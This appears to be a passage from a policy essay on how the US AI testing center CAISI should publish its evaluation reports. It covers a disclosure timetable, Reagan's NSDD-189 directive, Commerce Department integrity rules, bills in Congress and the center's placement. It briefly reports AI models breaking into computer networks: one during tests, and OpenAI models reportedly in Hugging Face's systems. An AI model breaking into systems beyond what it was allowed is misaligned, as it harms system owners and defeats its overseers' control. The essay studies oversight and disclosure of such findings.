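| 5 | Nothing new | Draft summary, to check for errors and trade secrets | Nothing yet | Draft summary and annex, to check for secrets |
| 12 | Nothing new | Questions from the testers about its planned fix | A classified briefing for the relevant committees | The same briefing |
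| 35 | Nothing new, or a signed reason for withholding the summary | The final text | The final summary and annex | The final summary and annex |
| 40 (launch) | The model's name and the summary | – | – | – |
| 90 | A general account of the method, or a signed reason for withholding it | Notice of what will appear | Any reason for further delay | Any reason for further delay |

On launch day, customers would learn that the model had broken into the network in 7 of 10 attempts with its safeguards off, and how well the safeguards worked when the testers switched them on. The summary should include the number of runs so readers can judge how reliable the result is. It would not mention the mail server, so it could appear on time even if the manufacturer had not finished fixing the server.

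The security agencies might want to keep the mail-server flaw secret for longer so they can use it for spying. The US government already decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it open. Even if they decided to keep the flaw secret, they would have no reason to withhold a summary that does not describe it.

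Congress gets its briefing 28 days before the launch. Under a voluntary system, the developer could launch anyway, but legislators could at least question it first. If an official withheld the summary on day 35, the public would know that CAISI had tested a model for hacking ability and who had withheld the result.

### The 1985 directive on open research

The United States has had a policy on restricting research since the Cold War. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson reported in 1982 that a good deal of technology had leaked, but little of it through open scientific communication. President Reagan then set the policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued on 21 September 1985. *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (National Research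 Council, 2007) reprints the text.

The directive covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development. An agency must decide whether the work needs to be classified before it awards a grant or contract. If the agency does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers carry it out or report it unless a statute allows that.

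The National Research Council explains that, under Reagan's directive, the government accepts the risk that adversaries may benefit from open research, because openness matters so much to security and other national aims. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the directive remained in force.

Agencies have weakened it by inventing categories between secret and open. University officials told the Council that funders increasingly labelled research "sensitive but unclassified" and then demanded limits on sharing it. The presidents of the National Academies had warned in 2002 that such vague labels left scientists and enforcers unsure what the rules were. A university that let a sponsor review a paper before publication could also lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research.

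According to the Council's account, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, openly funded work on wireless sensor networks in the mid-1990s, and an active academic field grew up around it. DARPA later moved to classify or restrict the technology. Academic research on its security uses dwindled, while the National Science Foundation paid for scientific uses of much the same methods. The example comes from someone who favoured openness, but it suggests that restrictions imposed late can drive researchers away from the problems the government most wants solved.

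NSDD-189 gives CAISI's evaluators little direct protection. Reagan issued it for grants and contracts at universities and laboratories, not for reports by government employees. A test of a company's unreleased model also looks more like proprietary research than fundamental research. The directive better fits CAISI's work on testing methods and the work of academics with federal grants. Because it is presidential policy, a later president can replace it.

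Its principle would still be useful. If officials had to either classify a test report or publish it, they could keep it secret only by showing that it met the legal standard for secrecy, and a censorship score for a Chinese chatbot would be very unlikely to meet it. However, a classified report is off limits to colleagues without clearances, most foreign partners and nearly all the companies that need to defend themselves, so a classify-or-publish rule works well only alongside a public summary.

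### What protects scientists at the Commerce Department

Scientific integrity policies, the rules by which agencies protect their scientists' work and speech from political interference, apply directly to government employees but vary widely. *Publish and Perish* (2018), a survey by PEER, a nonprofit that defends public employees, found that Fish and Wildlife Service scientists only had to tell a supervisor before publishing, while Energy Department scientists needed a supervisor's approval. The Environmental Protection Agency had promised a clearance procedure but had not written one.

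Commerce Department Order 219-1 required researchers to submit written work to the head of their agency or a deputy for approval. The agency had to answer "in a timely manner" and could not base its decision on what the research implied for policy, budgets or management. Researchers could appeal a rejection within the department. Scientists could talk to journalists about their official research without asking first. NIST also required its internal Editorial Review Board to review all official writing.

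As written, these are good rules that would forbid a manager to block a study because it embarrassed the White House. But they don't define "timely" in days, and the order covers only fundamental research, so an official could argue that it excludes a test of a commercial model. The order also binds only the Commerce Department, whereas the reported instruction to pause CAISI's reports came from Trump administration officials including the national cyber director. PEER found that scientists had no legal way to challenge an agency that blocked a paper. However, the National Weather Service union's contract exempted its members from the review.

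PEER described the rules of December 2018, which may since have changed. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that required agencies to return to the integrity policies of January 2021 until they had written new ones, so the 2018 rules are a better guide than their age suggests. No public document shows whether anyone applied those rules to CAISI's reports in 2026.

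In January 2023 the White House science office published a model scientific integrity policy for all agencies. One clause required scientists to get approval before saying or publishing anything that "could be construed" as judging or recommending a federal policy. PEER's *OSTP Slips Gag Rule into Model Scientific Integrity Policy* (2023) objected that research with consequences for policy is exactly the kind officials are tempted to suppress.

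The clause resembled one that Agriculture Department managers had used against an entomologist. They told him to take his name off a journal article on how growing a single crop reduces insect diversity, and barred him from speaking at a conference about the effects of genetically modified crops on pollinators. He later resigned. PEER opposed the clause and chose the example, but it shows how broadly a manager can interpret the words "could be construed".

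An AI evaluator would soon face the same difficulty. "This model broke into the network in 7 of 10 runs" is a finding. "The safeguards are too weak for release" is also a technical judgement, but an official could read it as criticism of a government framework that allowed the release. There is a fair case for some limit, because a specialist in hacking has no special authority on export controls, and readers may mistake a personal view for the government's. The Food and Drug Administration's policy met that concern more simply, by letting its scientists publish conclusions the agency disagreed with if they labelled the conclusions as their own.

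### The two bills

Two proposals in Congress would give CAISI a firmer legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, is behind both.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money for CAISI | Up to $20m a year, 2027–2032 | $100m a year, 2027–2029 |
| Location | Inside NIST, with an optional study of moving it | Inside the Commerce Department but outside NIST |
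| Private auditors | Not covered | CAISI would license them |
| State AI laws | Not covered | Overridden for three years |
| Status | Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026 | Discussion draft; not introduced as a whole |

The first bill would give the center its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's publication rules are weak. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up, would let the director publish evaluations as the director sees fit, but it would not require publication, set a deadline or create a register. Publications would have to follow NIST's internal review procedures only as far as the director found practicable.

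The bill also makes confidential any information that a developer gives the center for its work. The center could not publish that information without the developer's consent, and no level of government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. These limits are sensible for source code, but the bill does not specify whether a test score also counts as information from the developer, since testers need the developer's model to produce it. If it does, a developer could block the publication of unfavorable results. Adding a sentence that says the center owns the results it produces would fix this.

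The House Science Committee record lists amendments on AI agents, children's safety, automated research, money, hiring and explaining how models work, but none on publication. Members had good reason to notice this gap, because they met sixteen days after The Wall Street Journal reported the pause on CAISI's reports.

Money took up more of the debate. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The chairman, Brian Babin, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center should perhaps get more than the amendments proposed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling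 set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The bill would authorize the $20 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The amount is only a third more than the roughly $15 million CAISI has this year, including its temporary loan. The bill would also let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns. The section would expire five years after becoming law.

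The Great American AI Act is much larger. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June as a 269-page draft for public comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). It would authorise $300 million for CAISI over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice, so CAISI would gain power over the auditors but very little over the developers.

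The draft stalled over its three-year override of state laws, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats disliked the override, while some Republicans thought the regulation would hold back innovation. Its sponsors then began to introduce parts of the draft separately. On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

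Interest grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, members of both parties were urging House leaders to act (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). But the bill that would write CAISI into law seems to have gone no further than the June vote, the last entry in its legislative record (AIP, 2026, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

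### Who should run the center, and from where

Writing CAISI into law would stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing it with a memo, but the Secretary could still leave it without money or a leader. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, gives the Secretary three months to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for replacing one. After Chris Fall resigned in July, the center again had no permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Had a law like this one been in force, the acting head could have stayed on indefinitely.

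A fixed term of, say, five years would make it harder to punish a director for an unwelcome report, but the bill doesn't include one. Courts might strike down a strong protection that let the president dismiss a director only for misconduct. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though a lower-ranking official might be treated differently. A weaker rule, requiring the government to give Congress its reasons for a dismissal, would be legally safer, and would have required the government to explain itself when Collin Burns lost the post within days. An administration could evade either rule by pressing a director to resign, and a fixed term would also make it harder to remove a director who is bad at the job.

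Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department. The Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise and supercomputers. But moving CAISI to a department that routinely handles secrets would probably make publication harder, and CAISI would leave NIST, which has decades of practice publishing measurements that companies trust. The move also would not have prevented the June pause if White House officials ordered it.

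*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a separate laboratory that the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organisation would run, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The Federation argues that the laboratory could pay more than the civil service and attract researchers who want to publish. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation's example of a larger one is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

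Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up. The government would still need in-house experts, because federal rules require the sponsor to be able to judge the laboratory's work. An outside contract also offers limited protection from politics. For example, Hegseth stopped the work of the contractor that managed data for the Pentagon's weapons testers.

Sharing the work with the NSA is more promising than moving the center. The Office of Senator Budd asked for roughly this in June. The NSA could run tests that need secret techniques, while CAISI ran others with public or privately written tasks and based its reports on those tests alone. The separation matters because under American secrecy rules a document that draws on classified information becomes classified too. Developers would have to spend more time supporting two sets of tests. The separation would also be hard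 to maintain in a center with perhaps six or seven hacking specialists, some of whom would end up working on both sets.

H.R. 9363 would help modestly. It would give the center's director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That access would have been of some use in June 2026, when CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. The bill would also let the center share information and exchange staff with foreign institutes, except those in adversary countries.

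### Objections to binding rules

One view is that elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide what the government publishes, as they do with most of its other work. Nobody elects the staff of a testing center, and a report from CAISI could move share prices, upset negotiations with China or turn out to be wrong.

This objection is serious when applied to a director whom nobody can dismiss, but much weaker when applied to the five publication rules. Officials could follow all five and still withhold a report, as long as they signed the decision and gave a reason. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for a decision they never hear about. The rules also don't dictate policy, since a published score does not oblige anyone to restrict a model.

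Developers might respond by withdrawing from voluntary testing. The timetable above is meant to limit that risk by giving them the draft early and keeping an unreleased model's name private until launch. A company that objects to any bad news could still withdraw, and evaluators would then need a legal power of access to test its models.

A legal duty to publish may also fail. The Pentagon's weapons testers had their reports put behind a login despite a law on publishing them. A court might not let an outsider sue over a missing report unless Congress created that right. Even with that right, an outsider can wait a long time and get nothing. Protect Democracy waited nearly three months for the testing framework and was then refused.

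Congress has quicker remedies. It can withhold part of a department's management budget until a report arrives, although it would have to be willing to carry out the threat. It could also require CAISI to send each unclassified summary to the House and Senate committees the same day it goes to the reviewers. If the department then missed its deadline, a member of either committee could publish the summary without waiting for a court ruling or for the department to post it.
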